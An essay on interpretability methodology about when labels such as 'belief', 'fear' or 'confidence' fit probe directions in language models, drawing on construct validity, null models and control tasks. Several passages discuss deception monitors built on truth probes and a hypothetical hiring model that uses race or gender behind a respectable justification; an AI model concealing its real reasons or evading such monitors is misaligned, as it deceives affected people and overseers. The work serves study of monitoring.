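# Naming the internal variables of AI models: when a label such as belief, goal or emotion is justified, and what refutes it

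## Probes, directions and the problem of naming them

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by computing long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them. Interpretability researchers search these lists for quantities that rise and fall with something recognisable, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a character in a story is desperate. They usually name such a quantity with a word from psychology or everyday speech, such as "truth", "belief", "goal" or "fear". People then expect the quantity to behave as its name suggests, and the field has no agreed way to check whether it does.

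In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran factual claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" through a language model, then trained small classifiers to sort the true claims from the false ones using only the model's internal numbers. The classifiers did well, which could be taken as evidence that they detected what the model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe how they retested the classifiers with negated sentences, which the original data lacked. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance, even when the training data included some other negated sentences.

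Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also rejects the claim that it isn't, so the result counts against the name "belief", but it doesn't show which name is right. Herrmann and Levinstein list several properties that coincide with truth on almost any usable set of test sentences, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. A simpler possibility is that the classifier detects words that usually appear together, such as "Paris", "capital" and "France". It would then do well on the original sentences and poorly on the negated ones, though accuracy figures alone can't confirm this explanation either. Researchers still use such classifiers to measure belief. *Believe It or Not (2025)*, which studies how deeply models adopt false facts implanted by training, applies a truth classifier "to measure model belief".

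### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's list. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probability of each possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability.

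An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer and position. In a real model the list has thousands of entries, so an activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and the readout is a single number that measures how far an activation lies along it.

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent the features of their input as directions. Much of the encouragement for it came from older work on word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. But the hypothesis holds often enough that researchers now usually start by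 looking for directions.

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose activations had only two entries, and three true sentences produced (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), while three false ones produced (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The true sentences average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). The difference of means, (3, 1), is the "truth direction". The readout of a new activation (a, b) along this direction is 3a + b, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. A new sentence with activation (3, 1) gets a readout of 10, and one with activation (1, 0) gets 3. A strict projection also divides by the direction's length, here √10, which changes the scale of the readouts but never their order.

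The researcher used the label "true" only once in this calculation, to sort six sentences into two piles. If the labels "often repeated online" and "seldom repeated online" also fit those piles, the result would still be (3, 1). The direction alone therefore doesn't show which description the researcher had in mind.

In practice, finding a direction involves more choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories (12 on each of 100 topics) about a character experiencing that emotion. They fed the stories back in, averaged each emotion's activations from the 50th token onward, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Their "afraid" direction therefore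 marks how stories about fear differ from stories about emotions in general, which is not quite how they differ from stories without emotion. The team also found that things unrelated to emotion could affect the readouts. To reduce this, they identified the main directions that accounted for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text, and removed those from every emotion direction.

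### Probes, scores and features

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a label from activations. The common linear version multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights so that the probe labels the training examples correctly as often as possible. The weights of a linear probe also define a direction, which usually differs from the difference of means because training selects for the best separation between the examples. The probe receives only the activations, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

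A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the label. Lee and colleagues describe an early experiment on a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the label to whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%. The first probes had missed board information that was already in the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature definition and dataset.

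Researchers use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", to score a readout without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Take the direction (3, 1) again and four new sentences, two true ones with readouts 10 and 6 and two false ones with readouts 8 and 3. There are four ways to pair a true sentence with a false one, and the true sentence scores higher in three of them (10 against 8, 10 against 3, and 6 against 3, but not 6 against 8), so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A score near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards, so the activations still contain plenty of information about the label, and flipping the sign of the readout would recover it.

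Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labels before training. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. After training, researchers look at the passages where a feature is most active and name it from what those passages have in common. The best-known example is a feature in an earlier Anthropic model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The name is a person's summary of a sample of passages, so a different sample or a more sceptical reader might have produced a different name.

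Two further operations change the model's activations instead of just reading them. Steering adds a direction to them while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, to see whether the behaviour depended on it.

### What hangs on a name

If a readout tracks belief, we can expect certain results in situations nobody has tested yet. The readout should stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence, and it should help predict what the model does when the fact matters to a task. If the readout instead tracks familiar pairings of words, we lose that reason to expect either result. On one pragmatic view, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* adopts, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it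 as an agent with that belief.

Safety monitoring relies on the same predictions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models (2026)* notes that researchers define many worrying behaviours, such as deception and scheming, through a model's beliefs and intentions. Deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, so a deception monitor needs some way to tell what the model takes to be true. Linear truth probes are an obvious candidate because they take little compute. But the monitor's operator has to know what it measures, and Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes a probe that fits the names "truth" and "the answer the task prescribes" equally well on all its training examples. In a more everyday example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a company lets a model interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model could rely on race or gender and still give a respectable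 justification, and only a correctly named internal variable would help anyone catch it. For emotions, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues, suggests watching for spikes in "desperation" or "panic" as an early warning of bad behaviour.

Names also matter for AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to consider. A high reading looks more like a sign of suffering when the direction is called "fear" than when it is called "direction 34", even if the numbers are identical. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether language models could have subjective experience, and Anthropic states that none of the findings settle whether models feel anything. People can easily forget that caveat once they start using the word "fear", because most of them think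 of fear primarily as a feeling.

### An old complaint

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott objected to programmers who named the parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021), and may well mislead themselves most. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. McDermott called names that fail this test wishful mnemonics.

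Experts may knowingly use these names as shorthand. Mitchell grants that engineers who say a game-playing program "thought" it would win don't mean it literally, but argues that the shorthand misleads the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing.

Someone who names a truth direction has at least seen it separate true sentences from false ones, whereas McDermott's programmer named the loop before it had done anything. Anthropic argues that calling a model "desperate" points to a specific, measurable pattern that affects behaviour, and that people who refuse such vocabulary altogether are likely to miss important things the model does. This is a fair point about the pattern, but the pattern would exist under any name, and whether "desperate" is the right one remains open. Psychologists ask the same sort of question about their own tests under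 the heading of construct validity. To apply McDermott's exercise, a researcher could call the direction G0034, list everything anyone has observed about it, and see whether a reader of the list would arrive at "desperate" unprompted.

### What the word "fear" can assert

Naming a variable is hard partly because the same label can be used for different claims. Someone who labels a variable "fear" may mean only that the model encodes the concept of fear. The variable should then respond whenever fear is the topic, even in a dictionary entry where nobody is afraid. Or they may mean that the model tracks a particular character's fear. In a story where a sailor panics while the captain stays calm, the variable's value should then be high when the text turns to the sailor and low when it turns to the captain, whether or not the word "fear" appears. The strongest claim is that the model itself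 is in a state that works like fear.

A single high reading for fear cannot show whether it reflects fear as a topic, the user's fear, or a fear-like state in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues used a prompt in which a user writes that someone is breaking into their apartment and their phone is almost dead. The message is about fear, the user is plainly afraid, and if an AI system could be in a fear-like state, this might well be an occasion for it. We would therefore expect a high reading under any of the three interpretations.

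People also disagree about what "works like fear" requires. Sofroniew and colleagues set a fairly modest standard. They use the term "functional emotions" when a model expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and its internal representations of the emotion concept cause this. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross ask for more in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, memory favours what is emotionally striking, and the body prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as part of the emotion and expect them to last through the episode and then fade. They argue that, by this standard, Anthropic's researchers found something closer to a representation of emotional concepts than to the emotional states themselves. *Functional Emotion Without Character*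 (2026) similarly holds that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Even the stricter standard is about function. Goldenberg and Gross explicitly say that a lack of conscious feeling would not disqualify a model, so meeting their standard would not establish that the model feels anything.

"Belief" is similarly ambiguous, because language models often write in other voices. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)* uses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. Suppose a model is speaking as a medieval physician and a truth probe gives a high reading on a sentence about the four humours. The reading might reflect what the physician would believe, or what the model itself would rely on if it were then asked for medical advice.

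## Stating what the name claims before testing it

To make a label such as "fear" or "belief" testable, a researcher has to specify which sense of the word is meant and list, before seeing the results, which ones would count against it. These words have so many associations that almost any result can be made to fit them afterwards. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1940s and 1950s. They explained the results of questionnaires and rat experiments with states that nobody could observe directly, such as "drive" and "anxiety", and had to work out what would show that such an explanation was wrong.

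### Shorthand and hidden causes

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, divided theoretical terms into two kinds. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relationship between things people can measure. The resistance of a wire, for example, is only a measure of how much current will flow at a given voltage. If the measurements hold, the only remaining question is whether the term is convenient. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, refers to something beyond the measurements, so it can be wrong even if all the measurements are right. Physicists can derive the law linking a gas's pressure and volume by assuming that the gas consists of tiny moving particles, but the law doesn't imply that the particles exist.

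MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted both sorts of term but objected to switching from one to the other without saying so. Their example was Freud's libido, which may enter a discussion as a general term for basic strivings but later flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. The theory then requires something in the nervous system that behaves like a fluid, and nobody has argued that one exists.

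The meaning of "truth direction" can shift in the same way. If the phrase means only "the average activation on these true sentences minus the average on these false ones", it refers to an intervening variable, and the subtraction guarantees that it exists. Once someone adds that the model uses this direction to produce its answer, or that the readout will drop when the model lies, the phrase refers to a hypothetical construct, and the subtraction is not evidence for either claim.

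### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what evidence could support a hypothetical construct. Psychologists could already check a test's predictive validity (whether its scores forecast a later outcome), concurrent validity (whether they agree with another measure taken at the same time) and content validity (whether its items fairly sample the material it should cover). These checks all assume that an acceptable standard already exists. Construct validity is for cases like anxiety, where no single outcome or set of items fully defines the quality. A probe's accuracy on new labelled examples is a form of concurrent validity by this classification, since it shows only agreement with the labels.

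Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test X that correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. This number has no interpretation yet, so there is nothing to dispute. If a researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Suppose X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this whole pattern if X measured anxiety but not if it measured ambition, and the near-zero correlations are much of the evidence against ambition.

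Cronbach and Meehl called the full set of predicted relations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. So the network has to be written down before anyone can test it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

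The predictions that come with a label should also specify how strong each relation should be. Cronbach and Meehl would have been suspicious of an intelligence test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren, because it would track age too closely to be measuring intelligence. Likewise, a "confidence" readout that perfectly separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones would be a poor candidate for confidence, because confidence is sometimes misplaced. Meehl (1990) contrasted theories that predict a number with weak ones that predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that some correlation isn't zero. With thousands of test sentences, almost any direction will correlate slightly with almost any label, so weak predictions are very easy to meet.

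Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, so researchers should measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Different methods should agree about the same trait (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too well (discriminant validity). In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected the method, perhaps each child's general popularity, far more than courtesy. Three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, but between .29 and .48 with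 parts of a general mental alertness test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

A direction found from short stories could have the same fault. A researcher could check a "fear" direction by deriving directions for fear and anger from stories, and again from dialogues. The two fear readouts should agree more closely than the fear and anger readouts from the stories do.

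Psychologists have mostly not kept to the 1955 standard. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Researchers also can't assume that a network found in people holds for language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a learner electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, while the least agreeable ones kept obeying. Anyone who applies a human trait name to a model therefore has to state which of the trait's relations in people they expect the model to share.

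### Representing something, and getting it wrong

Interpretability researchers can alter a model's internal state and observe the effect, which a psychologist with a questionnaire can't do. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding uses this ability to turn three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into experiments. On this account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it.

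The claim that a variable carries information about a property is the easiest to test. It is enough to find a probe that predicts the property from the variable on unseen inputs with an error below a set threshold.

To test whether the model uses information about a property, the researcher edits the activation so that probes for that property become less certain while probes for other properties keep giving roughly the same predictions. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%, and after the edit gives each 50%. This is evidence that the model was using information about singular and plural. If the edit instead produced 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output might be worse, but the model would still have chosen a singular verb, so the edit must have disturbed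 something else. Ideally, the edit should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows what form of the information the later layers read. In practice, Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample.

To test a claim of misrepresentation, the researcher makes the opposite edit. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the explanation gains support.

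A representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a petrol gauge reads half full when the tank is empty. Its error explains why the driver set off on a long journey and ran out. If we say instead that the gauge represents only the position of its own needle, it can never be wrong, but what it represents no longer explains anything the driver does, and no observation could count against our interpretation. The same happens when a researcher redefines "truth" to cover whatever sentences get a high readout. Harding also distinguishes error from absence, because activations that carry no information about a property don't represent it at all and so can't misrepresent it.

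Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and expects evidence for them to come in degrees, since no experiment can hold every other property fixed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes a similar set and explains why carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printer's. Someone finding their way with the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so for them the map represents only the streets. Yetman also denies that a representation has to lead to success. The map still represents the streets for someone who reliably gets lost because they always hold it the wrong way round.

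### Four claims of increasing strength

These ideas suggest ranking claims about internal variables by strength. The weakest is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from activations on examples outside its training set. A stronger claim is that the readout is selective, meaning that it changes with the named property and not when only something else changes. Showing this requires test cases where the property varies separately from others it could be confused with, as the negated sentences did for truth. To show that the model uses the variable, a researcher must also intervene on it and get the change in output that the name predicts. The strongest claim is that the variable plays the construct's role. This requires the variable to have the causes and effects that define the construct, including in situations not used to find it, and its errors to help explain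 the model's errors. Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed criteria for belief are requirements of this last kind.

Researchers often have evidence for one of these claims but report another. Lee and colleagues find that work on linear representations regularly conflates whether a feature forms in the activations with whether later computation uses it. A probe can only test whether the feature forms.

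Evidence that a model uses a variable can also be reported as evidence for the variable's name. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They built a "confidence" direction from 25 questions where the model favoured its best answer over abstaining by a wide margin and 25 where the margin was narrow. Steering along this direction changed the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0% between the two extremes, so something along it affects the choice. But the direction came from comparing cases that differed in how close the model was to abstaining, so we would expect the same result if it represented an inclination to abstain.

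In a further analysis, the team attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence, measured as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. Since the model abstains exactly when the abstain option is the most probable, this measure is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain. The team has better evidence for the name "confidence" from GPT-4o. They measured confidence in a separate run that offered no chance to abstain, and it predicted later abstentions, with an effect about ten times as large as those of question difficulty, the availability of relevant sources or features of the wording.

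### Fixing the model, the layer and the data

A claim can be clear about its strength and still be impossible to refute if it doesn't specify which cases it covers. Lee and colleagues make this argument about the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form, that all features are directions, can be refuted, and the way models represent the days of the week did refute it. Most researchers rely on the weak form, that some features are directions. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can always reply that it wasn't among the "some".

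Test results depend on the data as much as on the feature. One set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen" on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. A result about one model's activations also may not hold for its successor. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe under study isn't replaced.

Their remedy is to name the model, location, feature and dataset, and to choose a measure of error and a tolerance. The feature is linearly represented at that location if some linear readout keeps its average error on that dataset within the tolerance. If the error is the share of wrong classifications and the tolerance is 0.1, the readout has to be right at least 90% of the time. A claim that the model uses the feature must also specify an intervention and the change in output it should produce.

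Claims in this form are narrow, so they may not cover the future conversations on which someone wants to use a monitor. The researcher can extend a claim to more models and kinds of text, but each addition adds a way for the claim to be wrong.

### A claim sheet for "confidence"

All of this fits on one page, which we can call a claim sheet. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) is a good case to try it on. Language models answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Later they were shown the answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. This choice was introduced only after the rating. For Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran also computed a direction from the activations just after the answer, by taking their mean over the 100 answers with the highest confidence ratings and subtracting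 their mean over the 100 with the lowest.

Suppose a researcher wants to call this direction "confidence", in the usual sense of an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The sheet below shows what they might write before running any tests. The thresholds are examples, and another researcher could defend different ones, but nobody may change them after seeing the results.

| Entry | What the researcher commits to |
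|---|---|
| Claim | The readout is the model's estimate of how likely its chosen answer is to be correct. |
| Setting | Gemma 4 31B, layer 38, the position just after the answer, on factual questions with four options. |
| What should move it | Whether the answer is right. On new questions, the readout ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.70. |
| What should leave it unchanged | Rewording the question, or warning the model that mistakes are costly. Where the answer stays the same, the average readout shifts by less than 0.2 standard deviations. |
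| What it should cause | Abstention. Steering towards low confidence raises the abstention rate by at least 10 percentage points. |
| How it can be wrong | Some wrong answers have a high readout. Lowering the readout on these makes the model abstain more often. |
| Strongest rival | Token probability, meaning the probability the model gave to the option it chose. |
| What would sink it | Once the researcher removes what the readout shares with token probability, the remainder ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC below 0.55. |

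The warning about serious mistakes is meant to separate the likelihood that an answer is right from the willingness to commit to it, since the two usually go together. Higher stakes are a good reason to hesitate before committing to an answer, but they don't make it any less likely to be right.

Token probability is the strongest rival explanation because it is simple and separates right from wrong answers well. In Kumaran's four models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, it did so with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' own ratings. Answer length can't be the explanation here because every answer is a single option, but it would be a serious rival with free-form answers. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) shows that confidence scores can depend on length even when their designers have tried to adjust for it, and recommends predicting the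 score from length and keeping only the residual, the part that length doesn't predict. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) adds that if length also biases the grading of answers, the AUROC shifts systematically, and collecting more data doesn't correct the shift.

The last row uses the same residual method, with token probability in place of length. If the residual still predicts correctness, the readout contains evidence about the answer that token probability lacks, and the test does not refute the claim. If the residual predicts nothing, the readout is a noisy copy of token probability and should be labeled that way. If it predicts only whether the model will abstain, the readout is more closely related to willingness to commit to an answer.

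The claim is not refuted if a model's ratings predict abstention better than correctness, because a genuine estimate of correctness could do the same. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the ratings predicted abstention better by 0.16 AUROC on average. Suppose a model's estimates for four answers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the first and third answers are right, and the model abstains below 0.7. The estimates then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.75. Kumaran acknowledges this and relies on the residuals to decide between the two explanations.

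Kumaran ran the residual test on the ratings for four models and two question sets. The residuals predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while the median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. Gemma 4's activations showed a similar pattern. A probe at layer 38 predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A probe trained to predict correctness levelled off at about 0.66, so a direction that was not trained for this is unlikely to reach the 0.70 on the sheet. Steering affected abstention, even along the part of the direction that is independent of token probability, but that is expected under either name.

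On this evidence the claim would probably fail, and "readiness to commit" would be the better name. Kumaran found the same pattern in the ratings of four further models, which do write out their reasoning, and with a second wording of the abstention question. But the researcher with the sheet would be adopting this new interpretation after the first one failed, and Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data for any such revision. The warning about serious mistakes could provide that data. If the direction tracks readiness to commit, its readout should fall when the warning appears, and the researcher should write down the expected size of the drop before running the test.

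## Comparing the readout with random models and simpler predictors

The claim sheet for "confidence" listed token probability as the strongest rival explanation because that explanation suited a multiple-choice quiz. Other rivals apply to almost any readout. A good score can come from luck, a probe flexible enough to fit anything, or the words of the text, regardless of what the model has learned.

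A well-known brain-imaging study shows how chance can look like a finding. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, separately for each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume). Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels differed at p < 0.001, a threshold that noise alone would pass about once in 1,000 tests, or about eight times in 8,064. Once the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed. In the journal version, they found that 193 of 260 comparable studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* made such a correction, so about a quarter did not.

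Interpretability researchers also run many tests at once, since they can try every layer, position and direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the experiment with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations passed p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

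The correlations are chance results, like the salmon's voxels, and the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction. A probe's success can be harder to dismiss, because the information it finds can really be in the activations even though training didn't put it there. A random network consistently turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different activations, so a probe can learn which reviews contain which words.

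### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four types. Estimation error means the result would change with another sample or random seed, or that nobody corrected for the number of tests. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example when a researcher looks for a single "day of the week" direction in a model that arranges the days in a circle.

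Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both predict every output correctly, so more data of the same sort will never decide between them. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0.

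The last type is a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, as when a researcher measures whether a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it. The BERT demonstration combines this mismatch with estimation error. Ordinary statistics can address estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can address much of the mismatch. Neither can resolve non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest problem. For example, a truth probe may beat every random network and still track what most people believe rather than what is true.

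### Choosing a null model

A null model is a system known to lack the proposed mechanism. The researcher runs the same analysis on it as on the model being studied. Different null models rule out different rival explanations, so a report should state which one the researcher used.

| Null model | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the words of the text are enough to produce the score. |
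| Random layers, trained embeddings | The information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that tokens start with before the first layer. |
| One layer or block reinitialised | What that part of the network learned makes no difference to the readout. |
| Shuffled labels | The probe would score this well on any labels. |
| Early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved early in training) | The readout was just as good before the model acquired the ability it is supposed to explain. |

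*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations. These do little to test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe retrained on rotated activations can perform just as well. They are better suited to testing claims about a fixed direction or about individual entries of an activation.

To turn the comparison into a test, the researcher runs the analysis on B null models and counts the number, k, that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1), where adding 1 to both counts keeps it above zero. If three of 100 randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 null models, since the smallest possible value with 20 is 1/21, or about 0.048.

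The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. On film-review sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers were starting to outperform the random copies, so a sample larger than 1,000 sentences might have shown a difference. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

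In the third task, a probe on a small model, Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers help predict location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

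If a readout does no better on a trained model than on a random network, its score is not evidence that the model learned to compute the property. The readout may still be correct, because both the trained and the random BERT layers contain information about parts of speech.

A control with shuffled labels can be too easy to beat if the shuffle destroys simple patterns that the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let it solve a task when copied into a direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which left that pattern intact. All 50 real probes still beat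 their controls, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Control tasks

That design comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, whatever activations it received. Their numbers are outdated because they come from ELMo, a 2018 language model, but researchers still use the method.

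Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help with this. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

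A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

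Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and it reached 96.3% on an untrained network. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0), and lowest on the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes relied on recognising individual words, which was easier in the first layer and easier still in the untrained network.

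A weakness of this method is that activations encode which word the model is reading, so a good score on the control task is partly due to the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the same paper had suggested it was selective.

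High selectivity also rules out only memorisation. A probe that detects whether a statement is often repeated online, rather than whether it is true, could still be perfectly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the named property.

### How much work the probe does

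Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measured the effort needed to predict labels from activations. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. For example, it takes no bits if p is 1 and one bit if p is one half.

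Bob also needs the probe, and in online coding he trains it himself. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a probe. They then both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block while Bob uses it to decode. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far, until Bob has all the labels. The description length is the total number of bits sent. It is short if the probe can learn the rule from a few examples.

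Suppose Alice has eight labels, each true or false. The first two take one bit each to encode. For a real property, the probe might then give the correct label a probability of 0.8 on the next two examples and 0.95 on the last four. These two groups take about 0.64 and 0.30 bits, so the description length is 2.94 bits. For random labels, the probe might still give the correct label a probability of only 0.5 on the next two, which take two bits, and 0.8 on the last four, which take 1.29. The description length is then 5.29 bits. Both probes get the last four labels right, so accuracy on those labels would not distinguish them.

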